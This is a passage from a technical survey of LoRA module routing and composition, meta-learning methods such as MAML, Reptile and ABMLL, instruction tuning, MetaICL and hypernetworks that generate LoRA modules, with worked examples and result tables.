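Performance on sentiment holds up when one dataset's module is removed because the collection has modules for three other sentiment datasets. FLAN counts a task as unseen only if the whole cluster of similar tasks was held out of training, so sentiment would not qualify. The pronoun result is only nominally a success, because the task's own module already scored close to the 50% that guessing gives on a two-way choice.

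SQuAD, a reading test that exists in two versions, makes the point most clearly. The second version adds questions that the passage can't answer, and the model has to recognise them. Without its own module, the first version scored 64, against 68 with it. The second scored 14, against 62. The module for version two had learned everything that version one needs, but the module for version one had never met an unanswerable question, and no mixture of the other modules supplied that skill. (Each task had only 50 test questions, so small differences mean nothing, but this one isn't small.)

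### One module at a time, at full strength

A LoRA module is trained with its update at full strength, so a router that gives it a weight of 0.64 applies it at a strength it was never trained for. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing exactly one module for each token and adding its whole update. Because an all-or-nothing choice gives the router no gradient to learn from, training uses the hard choice to compute the output and the router's underlying probabilities to compute the gradient.

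They used reinforcement learning to train five modules, for school mathematics, science questions, medical exam questions, yes-or-no reading questions and judging grammar. They then froze the modules and trained the router, together with a small extra LoRA module in the attention layers, on up to 1,000 solutions per dataset written by the five modules. On those five datasets, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the router and modules averaged 72.1%, compared with 70.8% for a method that blends two modules and keeps training them. A much simpler system, which classifies the prompt and uses one module for all of it, scored 72.8%.

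Two further tests used SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. No module had trained on either dataset.

| Model | SVAMP, parent | SVAMP, routed | SST-2, parent | SST-2, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.7 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 88.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 82.0 | 85.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |

The jump from 1.7% to 81.3% almost certainly does not reflect better arithmetic. The same parent model scored 1.8% on GSM8K, which is far too low for an instruction-tuned model of that size, and the modules' training rewarded a fixed answer format that the scoring probably needs. The 8-billion-parameter model, which already scored well, gained only 3.7 points. SVAMP is also a new dataset for a familiar task, since one of the modules trained on similar word problems. SST-2 is more interesting because none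 of the five modules had trained on sentiment. But the extra attention module trained on all five datasets at once, and no module was tested alone on SST-2, so routing may not explain the result. Molavi and colleagues claim only transfer to related tasks.

Each of these routers must use at least one module. PHATGOOSE always picks two, with weights that add up to 1, even when no module in the collection suits the input. This matters for an unseen task because the parent model with no module added may be the best choice, as it was for the mathematics models in Chen's test.

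*CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) adds this choice for a single fine-tuned model. It compares the model with its parent on the training answers and marks the tokens that the parent gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. A small router learns to predict those tokens from the parent's internal activity. The parent generates all other tokens alone, except in doubtful cases, where the system blends the two models' predictions. With Gemma 3 4B fine-tuned on GSM8K, general test scores were 59.2% for the parent, 52.5% for the fine-tuned model and 61.4% for the combination. On SVAMP, which neither model had trained on, the scores were 48.7%, 50.7% and 56.0%. The fine-tuned model ran on only about 30% of the tokens. SVAMP is again a familiar kind of task, but the result suggests that a collection of modules would be safer on unfamiliar input if the parent were one of the candidates.

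### Composition or similarity?

Most of the gains seem to come from modules trained on tasks similar to the new one. Scores fall sharply when the new task needs something no module has learned. Three results could be read as evidence of composition, but they are not equally trustworthy.

On CB, a very small entailment dataset, PHATGOOSE scored 71.7%, compared with 59.9% for the best single module. It hardly ever used that module and drew on many others. Across all the test datasets, its score had almost no relation to how closely its choices matched the best module's (a correlation of −0.2). So the router did more than find the closest task. But mixing several modules can raise a score without joining their skills, because their errors partly cancel, as they do in an average of several forecasts. Dhasade and colleagues found a small gain of this sort even for tasks that had their own module,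 where a mixture of three modules reached 101.2% of that module's score.

Molavi and colleagues wrote prompts that each contain a mathematics problem and a yes-or-no reading question, a combination none of the systems had trained on. A system that picks one module for the whole prompt got 61.6% of the mathematics and 63.9% of the reading questions right, while one that routes each token separately got 59.0% and 73.0%. This is good evidence that a router can switch modules partway through a prompt, but it doesn't show composition in the sense Chen's test requires, because the two questions don't depend on each other.

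The third and most convincing result comes from Chen and colleagues. They returned to the two modules that had failed to combine facts about real people's spouses and homes, and added worked examples about invented people to the training data for both. Each example wrote out the two steps of finding the spouse and then finding where the spouse lives. Arrow's accuracy rose from below 10% to between 74% and 95%. Accuracy stayed below 12% when the examples left out the written steps, and never passed 36% when only one module was trained on the examples.

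In a stricter version, neither module was trained on the tested combination, even for invented people. One was trained on worked examples about where a person's spouse studies, and the other on examples about where a person's child lives. Arrow still reached 43% to 92%, depending on the model. Averaging the same modules stayed below 8%, so the choice of module at each step mattered. The modules joined facts that they had learned separately, but only after each had also learned to break down such questions.

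That condition is hard to meet with modules taken from a public site, whose makers had no reason to include such examples. Chen and colleagues found that even a fuller collection did not combine well on its own. They trained ten modules, five on single relations and five on pairs of relations, and Arrow scored between 1% and 21% on a pair that none had covered. Someone who controls the training of every module could add a shared set of worked examples to each dataset, but would need to know in advance roughly what kind of reasoning the new tasks will require.

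## Does meta-learning make models adapt better to unseen tasks?

Public modules could combine separately learned facts only after being trained to combine them. Meta-learning applies the same idea to adaptation. During training, the model adapts to many small tasks, and the training loss is its error after adapting to each one. Whether this beats simpler training depends mostly on what it is compared with. Meta-learners have a clear advantage when the training tasks contradict one another, so that no single model could do them all. In image classification, good ordinary pretraining has matched them. For language models, the best recent gain is about three percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks.

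### Scoring the model after it adapts

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the best-known method, MAML. Joint training, the ordinary way to learn many tasks, looks for weights θ with a low total loss Σ Lᵢ(θ) over the tasks i. MAML minimises the total loss after each task has had its own small update:

Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

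Here α is the size of the update and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on task i. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a few tasks, with a support set and a query set for each.
2. In the inner loop, start from θ and take one or a few gradient steps on each task's support set. This gives a separate θᵢ′ for each task.
3. In the outer loop, measure each θᵢ′ on its query set and update the shared starting point: θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is a second step size.

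Only the inner loop runs on a new task. A fair test needs tasks that played no part in training. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the usual split into separate tasks for training, monitoring progress, and the final test.

### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose the model is a single number θ, and each task has the loss ½a(θ − c)². The best θ for the task is c, and a sets how steep the loss is. Task 1 has a = 1 and c = 0, and task 2 has a = 4 and c = 1. The inner loop takes one gradient step with learning rate 0.2.

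Joint training minimises ½θ² + 2(θ − 1)², which gives θ = 0.8. This is close to task 2's optimum, θ = 1, because an error of the same size adds four times as much to the loss on task 2 as on task 1.

An inner step multiplies the distance from c by 1 − 0.2a. This factor is 0.8 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2, so one step removes a fifth of the error on task 1 and four-fifths of the error on task 2. The total loss after the step is

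0.32θ² + 0.08(θ − 1)²

which is lowest at θ = 0.2. MAML therefore starts close to task 1, which is slow to learn, and leaves the inner step to deal with task 2. After one step the total loss is 0.064, compared with 0.208 from the joint starting point.

Before the step, MAML's starting point has a total loss of 1.30, against 0.40 for the other, so a meta-learned starting point can be a poor model without adaptation. The advantage also depends on adaptation being short, since after 20 inner steps the total loss is below 0.0001 from either start.

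### Two cheaper versions

The outer loop is expensive because θᵢ′ itself depends on θ. By the chain rule, each task's contribution to the outer gradient is

(I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss. First-order MAML leaves out the bracket and uses ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ′) alone. In the example, the second derivative is a, so this version ignores part of the difference in learning speed between the tasks. It settles at θ = 0.5, and its loss after one step is 0.100.

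Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced, is simpler still. It trains on one task for k steps to reach new weights θ̃, then moves the starting point part of the way towards them:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Reptile needs no separate query set. With k = 1 it is the same as joint training, so it can only differ from joint training by taking several steps on each task before moving on.

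| Method | Start θ | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, or Reptile with k = 1 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.208 |
| Reptile with k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.413 | 0.175 |
| First-order MAML | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| MAML | 0.20 | 1.300 | 0.064 |

Nichol and colleagues explain why first-order MAML and Reptile work despite using less computation than MAML. For small steps, the expected update of all three methods has two main parts. One lowers the average loss over tasks, as joint training does. The other makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps with the others. The second part's weight relative to the first is 2(k − 1)α in MAML, (k − 1)α in first-order MAML and ½(k − 1)α in Reptile, where α is the step size and k is the number of steps. The approximation behind these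 formulas fails when αk is large.

Dropping the second derivatives seems to do less harm in real networks than in the example. Finn and colleagues tested MAML with and without them on Mini-ImageNet, in tasks with five new classes and one labelled example of each. MAML reached 48.70% accuracy and first-order MAML 48.07%, and the network computation ran about a third faster without the second derivatives. The researchers suggest that second derivatives are close to zero in networks of this type, which are nearly linear over short distances.

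### Tasks that contradict one another

Meta-learning has its clearest advantage when the same input needs different outputs in different tasks. In a test by Nichol and colleagues, each task is to fit a sine wave with a different height and phase. The average of all the waves is zero everywhere, so joint training can do no better than a flat line. Reptile and MAML also start from roughly a flat line, but their internal features let them fit a new wave after training on ten points. In a similar test by Finn and colleagues, a MAML model given points from only one half of the range could still predict the rest of the wave.

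Finn and colleagues found the same with simulated robots that had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. MAML adapted much faster than a model pretrained on all the tasks together, which sometimes did worse than a model starting from random weights.

Image benchmarks create this kind of contradiction artificially by giving the same class a different label number in each task. In ordinary use, the input often reveals the task. A translation prompt, for example, makes the task clear without a support set. One model can then learn all the training tasks jointly, which removes much of the reason for meta-learning.

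### Does the model learn quickly, or does it already have the features?

MAML might help because the starting weights change quickly and usefully on a new task, or because they already contain features that suit it. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested these explanations by freezing parts of a trained MAML network during adaptation. When every layer could adapt, accuracy on new Mini-ImageNet tasks was 46.9% with one example per class and 63.1% with five. When only the output layer could adapt, it was 46.3% and 61.0%. The output layer has to change because each task assigns the label numbers to classes anew.

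They also measured how similar each layer's activity was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was above 0.9 for the lower layers and below 0.5 for the output layer. The pattern was already there after 10,000 training iterations, so the network hadn't started with rapid learning and lost it later.

If the lower layers hardly change, the inner loop need not update them. Raghu and colleagues call this version ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the Mini-ImageNet tasks. On Omniglot tasks with 20 characters and one example of each, it scored 96.2%, against 93.7% for MAML. Its training iterations were 1.7 times as fast as MAML's, and it adapted to new tasks 4.1 times as fast.

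Most of MAML's success on these benchmarks therefore came from good features, but the training method still mattered for producing them. In the same study, features from ordinary multitask training did worse than those of a random network.

The finding may not hold when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images. The BOIL method does the reverse of ANIL, adapting the lower layers and leaving the output layer fixed. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL in this setting, which suggests that reusing features unchanged isn't the best approach there.

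### Ordinary pretraining catches up

If good features account for most of meta-learning's performance, a network that learns them through ordinary training should do as well. The first comparisons suggested otherwise. In Finn's Mini-ImageNet table, ordinary fine-tuning reached 28.9% with one example per class and 49.8% with five, far below MAML's 48.7% and 63.1%. But fine-tuning was a weak baseline, since it also scored below a simple nearest-neighbour lookup, which reached 41.1% and 51.0%.

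Later work compared meta-learning with stronger baselines. In 2019, Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once, then fitted only a new output layer to the few examples of each new task. This was competitive with the meta-learners of the time and did better than them when the test images came from another dataset. In 2020, Yonglong Tian and colleagues trained a network by ordinary classification, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features for each new task. This matched or beat the leading meta-learners on the standard benchmarks.

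Larger pretrained networks, such as the vision transformer that Hu and Li's team tested on Meta-Dataset, have strengthened the case against the inner loop. This doesn't make the inner loop useless, but researchers who claim it helps now have to show that it beats a well-tuned pretrained model.

### When the model ignores the support set

Some meta-learners never learn to adapt. Yin and colleagues give the example of a network that memorised the standard position of every training object. In their medical example, a system that suggests prescriptions memorises what worked for each training patient and never learns to use a new patient's history of drug responses.

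In MAML, memorisation happens when some value of θ solves all the training tasks without adaptation. The inner loop then has almost nothing to correct, so θᵢ′ stays close to θ, the query loss is low, and the outer loop gets no signal that adaptation needs to improve. Shuffling the labels prevents this in image classification, but it can't be used when each input needs its correct label, as in matching drugs to symptoms or predicting angles from pictures.

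Yin and colleagues propose a penalty that works without changing the tasks. A network that has memorised every task has to hold more information in its weights than one that reads the answer from the support set. They therefore give each weight a learned mean and a learned variance, and add to the loss

β KL(q(θ) ‖ r(θ))

Here q(θ) is the resulting distribution over weights, r(θ) is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that stores a precise fact needs a small variance, which moves q away from r and increases the penalty. The penalty applies only to weights that the inner loop doesn't adapt, so the model can use the support set without being penalized.

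An earlier version limited the information that passed from the query input to the prediction. It sometimes failed, and Yin and colleagues suspect that the network got around the limit by computing its answer early and storing it in a small part of the restricted signal.

Without a penalty, MAML and another type of meta-learner did little better than chance on new tasks in some experiments. Standard ways to reduce overfitting didn't help, but the new penalty improved results substantially. Its weight, β, needs tuning, since setting it too high would presumably also remove knowledge that every task needs.

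### Meta-learning a LoRA module

Full MAML is impractical for a large language model because it needs second derivatives and a separate copy of the adapted weights for each task. LoRA makes the problem much smaller because only the matrices A and B need to adapt. *MeTA-LoRA* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies first-order MAML to one shared LoRA module. In each iteration, it draws two tasks, takes three inner steps on eight examples from each, and updates the shared module using eight more examples per task.

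In one experiment they trained on five datasets covering school mathematics, paraphrase, reading and two kinds of commonsense question. They tested on MMLU, its mathematics questions scored again on their own, and BIG-bench Hard, none of which was used in training. The table gives the average of the three scores, in per cent, for two versions of Llama 2.

| Training examples | LoRA, 7 billion parameters | MeTA-LoRA, 7 billion | LoRA, 13 billion | MeTA-LoRA, 13 billion |
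|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 439,950 | 28.7 | – | 37.0 | – |
| 250 (50 per dataset) | 36.8 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| 500 (100 per dataset) | 37.0 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

MeTA-LoRA with 250 examples beats LoRA with all 439,950, by 10.3 points for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger. But plain LoRA with the same 250 examples also beats LoRA with all the data, by 8.1 and 6.5 points, so most of the difference doesn't come from meta-learning. Full-data LoRA training probably damaged the smaller model, which then scored only 29.4% on MMLU, where guessing among four choices gives 25%. Cheng and colleagues think the tasks interfered with one another in the single module.

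With equal data, meta-learning raises the smaller model's score by about two points and barely changes the larger model's. Removing only the inner loop lowered the average by at most 1.07 points.

These tests also don't measure how well the model adapts through further training, which is what the inner loop is meant to teach. The model only gets worked examples in its prompt, so the scores measure how good the starting point is as a finished model. On the smaller model, MeTA-LoRA took 3 hours to train and LoRA took 17, but LoRA's run covered nearly half a million examples. The two methods took about the same time per example.

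### A distribution over modules

Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, test adaptation more directly. Their method, ABMLL, treats each task's weights φᵢ as a random draw from a distribution centred on shared weights θ. A new task's weights should then lie near the shared ones, at a distance that depends on how much the training tasks varied. In simplified form, ABMLL minimises

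Σ [−log P(Dᵢ | φᵢ) + β KL(q(φᵢ) ‖ p(φᵢ | θ))] + β KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term measures how well the task's weights predict its data Dᵢ. The second keeps those weights close to the shared ones, and the third keeps the shared ones close to a fixed starting assumption p(θ). Four pairs of LoRA matrices produce the means and variances. All tasks share these pairs (hence "amortized"), so memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

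A language model has so many weights that the KL terms would overwhelm the data if they counted in full (β = 1). Accuracy on the validation tasks was 64.5% with β = 1, peaked at 75.2% with β = 10⁻⁸, and fell to 60.6% with β = 10⁻¹⁶, when almost nothing tied the tasks together.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B and then gave each model five gradient steps, on batches of two examples, from every new dataset. The comparison includes Reptile and two versions of plain LoRA. "Mixed" LoRA trains on all the data shuffled together, and "one task at a time" LoRA takes five steps on each task before moving to the next, as the meta-learners do. These are average accuracies over the two models, in per cent:

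| Held-out tasks | Parent | LoRA, mixed | LoRA, one task at a time | Reptile | ABMLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, after training on classification | 43.3 | 69.0 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Classification, after training on mixed tasks | 43.3 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Entailment | 63.5 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Paraphrase | 57.1 | 61.6 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 63.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 74.7 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 77.3 |

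With the same training data, ABMLL beat LoRA on mixed data by an average of 3.3 points, and Reptile beat LoRA on mixed data by 2.6. ABMLL's lead was 2.4 points for Llama 3 and 4.1 for Qwen2. ABMLL used 7.6% more peak memory than ordinary LoRA.

Much of the gain in the first row seems to come from the training schedule. For Llama 3, training on one task at a time raised plain LoRA from 71.6% to 74.5%, though the two LoRA runs also used different learning rates. ABMLL added only 0.7 points more. On entailment and paraphrase, the same schedule hurt plain LoRA, so the meta-learners' advantage there is more convincing.

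The models in the first row were trained on 34 datasets and tested on 15, many of which are closely related to the training datasets. For example, models trained to detect attitudes in tweets about abortion and climate change were tested on tweets about feminism and atheism. Few of these tasks would count as unseen by FLAN's stricter definition. The entailment and paraphrase rows come closer to meeting it, because training left out nearly all datasets of the tested kind. However, one entailment dataset, SICK, appears in both the training and test lists, and the training data for the entailment row also include fact-checking, a similar task. The researchers also used the same tasks for validation and testing, so they chose when to stop training each model based on the tasks they report.

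The parent's scores are a poor baseline. Llama 3 alone scored 26.1% on the first row, where every question has at most four choices, so it was probably failing on the answer format. A better comparison would give the parent a few worked examples in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead compare against a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on prompts that contain worked examples. It averaged 75.1% over the five rows, slightly more than ABMLL's 74.3% without such prompts. Combining the two approaches gave 78.4%.

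They also tested the models from the first row, trained only on general classification, on legal and chemistry questions, with worked examples in the prompt. ABMLL beat ordinary fine-tuning on legal questions by 2.4 points with Llama 3 and 2.6 with Qwen2, and on chemistry questions by 0.5 and 5.0 points. This is their most demanding test, and the gains are about as large as on the easier ones.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) applies the same MAML-style objective to a different kind of task. The inner step is one gradient step on a piece of text, and the outer loss scores the model's answers to questions about that text. The aim is for the model to learn as much from that single step as it would from reading the text in its prompt.

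### How many training tasks, and how different?

*Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization* (Datta, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) models each task as a linear regression with p coefficients and assumes that most of the variation between tasks lies in k shared directions, where k is much smaller than p. A meta-learner can learn these directions from many tasks. It then has to estimate only about k numbers for a new task instead of p, which takes far fewer examples.

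Finding all k directions requires at least k tasks, however many examples each task has, because each task supplies only one set of coefficients. When there are few examples per task, the estimates are noisy and more tasks are needed.

Diversity can also hurt. Datta and colleagues use φ for the variance in each direction outside the shared ones, where the variance inside is 1. The share of all variation that follows the common structure is then

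k / (k + φ(p − k))

With p = 100 and k = 5, this share is 84% when φ = 0.01 and 34% when φ = 0.1. Small differences in many unshared directions add up, making the common structure harder to find and less useful once found. Tasks should therefore vary a lot along the shared directions and little elsewhere, which is hard to arrange without knowing those directions in advance.

Datta and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments by Kumar and others (not the group that studied distorted image features), which challenged the common belief that more varied training tasks are always better. Several families of meta-learner could do well when trained on repeated or similar tasks, perhaps because real networks get stuck in poor solutions or lack the capacity to use the extra variety.

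### Test tasks from somewhere else

The reasoning behind MAML depends on new tasks resembling the training tasks. In the two-task example, suppose a third task has a = 1 and c = 1, so it is slow to learn and its best value is at the opposite end from task 1. After one inner step, the loss is 0.013 from the joint starting point and 0.205 from MAML's. MAML's loss is sixteen times higher because its starting point had moved towards the slow training task.

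Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the gap between the loss on training tasks and the expected loss on new ones. Written out for n training tasks with m examples each, the bound is

√(2σ²D) + √(2σ²I₁/(nm)) + √(2σ²I₂/m)

Here σ measures how much the loss fluctuates, and D is the KL divergence between the training tasks' data and the new tasks' data. I₁ is the information that the shared parameters hold about the training data, and I₂ is the average amount that each task's adapted weights hold about that task's examples. More training tasks can shrink the second term, and more examples per task can shrink the second and the third. Neither changes the first term, so extra data of the same kind doesn't reduce the error allowed for a mismatch between training and test tasks.

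The real gap may be much smaller than this upper bound. If the training tasks contain inputs that the new tasks could never produce, D is infinite and the bound gives no information.

Liu also considers training on a broad range of tasks and testing on a narrow part of that range. Adding training tasks unrelated to the target can make that bound worse, because the number of relevant tasks stays the same. The bound can improve if the number of related tasks grows in proportion. The Meta-Dataset results roughly fit this. Training on seven datasets in addition to ImageNet helped with new characters and sketches, which those datasets covered, but not with the two unseen datasets.

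Experiments with MAML show the same weakness. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) notes that MAML-type methods do worse when training and test tasks come from different datasets, because the features they learned don't suit the new tasks. This follows from feature reuse, since a network that adapts mainly by changing its output layer can do little to fix features that don't fit.

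More data from the new task can make up for a poor starting point. In the third task above, 20 inner steps bring the loss below 0.001 from either starting point. In Liu's analysis, too, what a model learned from other tasks matters less as the examples per task increase. Meta-learning is therefore most useful when a new task has only a few examples and closely resembles the meta-training tasks.

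## Can training on many tasks let a model take up a new one without further training?

MAML needs a few gradient steps on every new task. A model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, or on many sets of worked examples, can often take on a new task from its prompt alone, with its weights unchanged. Scores on new tasks rise with the number and variety of training tasks, but they drop sharply when a new task requires something the model didn't learn from any training task. A more recent method trains a second network to write a LoRA module from a task description. So far, its modules have scored only about a point higher than a single module trained on all the tasks.

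### How reading examples can replace training on them

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of adaptation with one formula. A system uses some context c, such as a support set or an instruction, to choose parameters θ(c), then predicts the output for a query x with f(x; θ(c)). MAML chooses θ(c) by changing the weights. A prompted model keeps its weights, but the prompt changes its activations and therefore how it processes the query.

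A tiny model shows how close the two can be. Suppose it predicts θx, starts at θ = 0, and has two examples: the input 1 has the answer 2, and the input 2 has the answer 4. One gradient step of size α on the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − θxᵢ)² gives θ′ = αΣ xᵢyᵢ. With α = 0.2, θ′ is 2, so the prediction for a query x = 3 is 6. The same prediction can be written as

θ′x = αΣ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The right-hand side can be computed without new weights. It adds up the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the query: 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Attention layers compute weighted sums of this kind, so a transformer could in principle make the adapted model's prediction in a single forward pass. Yao and colleagues prove a more general equivalence for squared error, a linear output layer and fixed features. The proof shows what a forward pass can do, but large language models don't meet those conditions,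 so it remains open whether they work this way in practice.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with each task phrased as a request in ordinary language. If d is the instruction for a task, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(y | d, x)

summed over the examples of all the training tasks. There is no support set or inner loop, and nothing in the loss measures success on a new task. The method relies on the model learning to follow instructions in general from having followed dozens of particular ones.

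Two groups tested this in 2021. One built FLAN by fine-tuning a language model with 137 billion parameters, using 62 datasets and ten phrasings for each. For each test, they left the whole cluster of similar tasks out of training. Without worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Victor Sanh and colleagues built T0 from a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. They kept four kinds of task out of training: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets with a sixteenth as many parameters.

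FLAN's scores on held-out kinds of task rose as its designers added more task clusters to the training data, but only in large models. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered these scores. T0 succeeded with 11 billion parameters, which suggests that the training recipe matters as well as the size. Its developers found that using more phrasings for each dataset helped.

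Training on a broad mixture can also lower performance on the tasks in it. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on mathematics, code and general conversation, both separately and mixed. With 1/256 of the data, mixing mostly helped, probably because each skill had so few examples. With all the data, the mixed 7-billion-parameter model did worse on each skill than a model trained on that skill alone. Image networks showed the same trade-off on Meta-Dataset, where training on seven more datasets besides ImageNet lowered accuracy on new ImageNet classes.

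### Training on sequences of worked examples

MetaICL, which Sewon Min and colleagues also introduced in 2021, puts worked examples into the training input. Each training step draws one task, joins k + 1 of its examples into a single text, and minimises

−log P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

with k = 16 in the main experiments. The first k pairs are a support set and the last pair is a query, so this is the same kind of query loss that MAML's outer loop minimises. The forward pass over the examples plays the part of the inner loop. MetaICL is meta-learning in this sense, because training scores the model on how well it does a task after seeing that task's examples.

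MAML uses gradient descent as its fixed adaptation rule, while a MetaICL model learns its own way of using the examples. MetaICL also needs no second derivatives and no separate weights for each task. But the support set has to fit in the prompt, and the model keeps nothing from it once the prompt is gone.

Min and colleagues used 142 datasets and GPT-2 Large, a small model with about 770 million parameters. They divided the datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways, including one that tested only on entailment tasks and trained on none. MetaICL beat both the same model prompted with examples but not meta-trained, and multitask training without worked examples. Its lead was largest when the test tasks came from a different domain than the training tasks. It also beat a model with nearly eight times as many parameters. Training on more tasks, and on more varied ones, improved its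 performance.

Like MAML, MetaICL can lead to the memorisation that Yin and colleagues described, because a model can often identify the task from a language query without the examples. Shuffling the labels in image tasks avoids this.

### Many small datasets or one large one?

*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2025) uses such image tasks to compare sources of training data. In its method, GEOM, a frozen network turns each image into features. A transformer then receives 25 labelled images, five from each of five classes, followed by a query image with a placeholder for its label.

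The data came from Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets in ten domains, with three datasets in each. The researchers trained on the 27 datasets from nine domains, tested on the three from the missing domain, and repeated this for every domain. They compared three sources of training tasks:

- GEOM drew all five classes of a task from the same dataset.
- A merged version pooled the 27 datasets, so a task could mix classes from several domains.
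- A third version drew its tasks from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, against 163,200 in Meta-Album.

These are average accuracies on each held-out domain, in per cent. Guessing gives 20%.

| Held-out domain | 27 separate datasets | The same 27, merged | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 70.9 | 68.0 | 94.9 |
| Small animals | 62.0 | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| Plants | 55.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
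| Plant diseases | 74.7 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Microscopy | 47.2 | 46.6 | 44.5 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 73.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| Vehicles | 45.4 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| Manufacturing | 72.3 | 71.7 | 82.4 |
| Human actions | 60.7 | 61.9 | 79.6 |
| Printed characters | 32.1 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| Average | 59.5 | 58.7 | 64.2 |

Keeping the datasets separate was only 0.7 points better than merging them. ImageNet's larger lead comes mostly from large animals and human actions, where many of its classes also appear in the test datasets. Without those two domains, the averages are 57.9% for separate datasets, 57.2% for merged ones and 58.4% for ImageNet. A varied collection about an eighth the size of ImageNet was therefore roughly as good on domains with less overlap.

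The number of training datasets mattered more. Average accuracy was 53.3% with 9 datasets, 56.3% with 18 and 59.5% with 27, with no sign of levelling off. The gain was very uneven, as accuracy rose from 52.5% to 70.9% on large animals but only from 31.0% to 32.1% on printed characters.

To find out whether extra classes or extra images caused the improvement, Braccaioli and colleagues trained on three sizes of Meta-Album and tested on six datasets from outside it. Training on the smallest size, which had at most 20 classes per dataset, gave an average of 49.9%. The middle size had many more classes, still with 40 images per class, and gave 65.3%. The largest had the same classes as the middle one but far more images, and gave 65.6%. Extra classes helped far more than extra images of the same classes. Some of the test datasets, such as those of birds and aircraft, belong to domains in the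 training data, so this test was easier than the one in the table.

### Writing a LoRA module from a description

Prompting requires including the instructions and examples in every query. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can instead convert them once into a small module that is added to the model. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) first trained a language model on many tasks with their descriptions in the input, then trained a hypernetwork to generate such a module from each description.

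Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork to write LoRA modules for a frozen language model:

1. An embedding model turns the task description into a list of numbers.
2. The hypernetwork receives this list, together with learned codes for one layer and one weight matrix in that layer. It outputs the matrices A and B for that place. A single batch covers all the places.
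3. The language model, with the new module attached, answers a training example from the described task.
4. The gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss passes back through the frozen language model and changes only the hypernetwork.

The researchers also tried training a separate module for each task first and then teaching the hypernetwork to copy those modules. This transferred less well, averaging 61.8% on unseen benchmarks, compared with 66.3% when the hypernetwork was trained on the tasks' answers, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*.

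*LoRAGen*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, offers an explanation. Doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves the product BA unchanged, so many different pairs of matrices make the same module. A loss that compares A and B number by number penalises a hypernetwork for producing a different pair with the same effect. In a library of trained modules, tasks with similar descriptions had similar products BA, but their A and B matrices showed no such pattern. LoRAGen therefore compares the products, matching their direction and largest components.

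### How much does the generated module add?

The natural comparison is with a single LoRA module trained on all the same tasks. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reran Text-to-LoRA with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the parent model, training on 479 datasets and testing on ten benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science and coding that were not among them.

| Method | Trained parameters | Average score |
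|---|---|---|
| Parent, plain prompt | – | 55.8 |
| Parent, task description in the prompt | – | 60.6 |
| Parent, three worked examples in the prompt | – | 61.0 |
| One LoRA module for all 479 datasets | 3.4 million | 65.4 |
| Zhyper | 4.2 million | 65.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 110 million | 66.4 |
| Hyperdecoders (a new module for every query) | 55 million | 67.3 |

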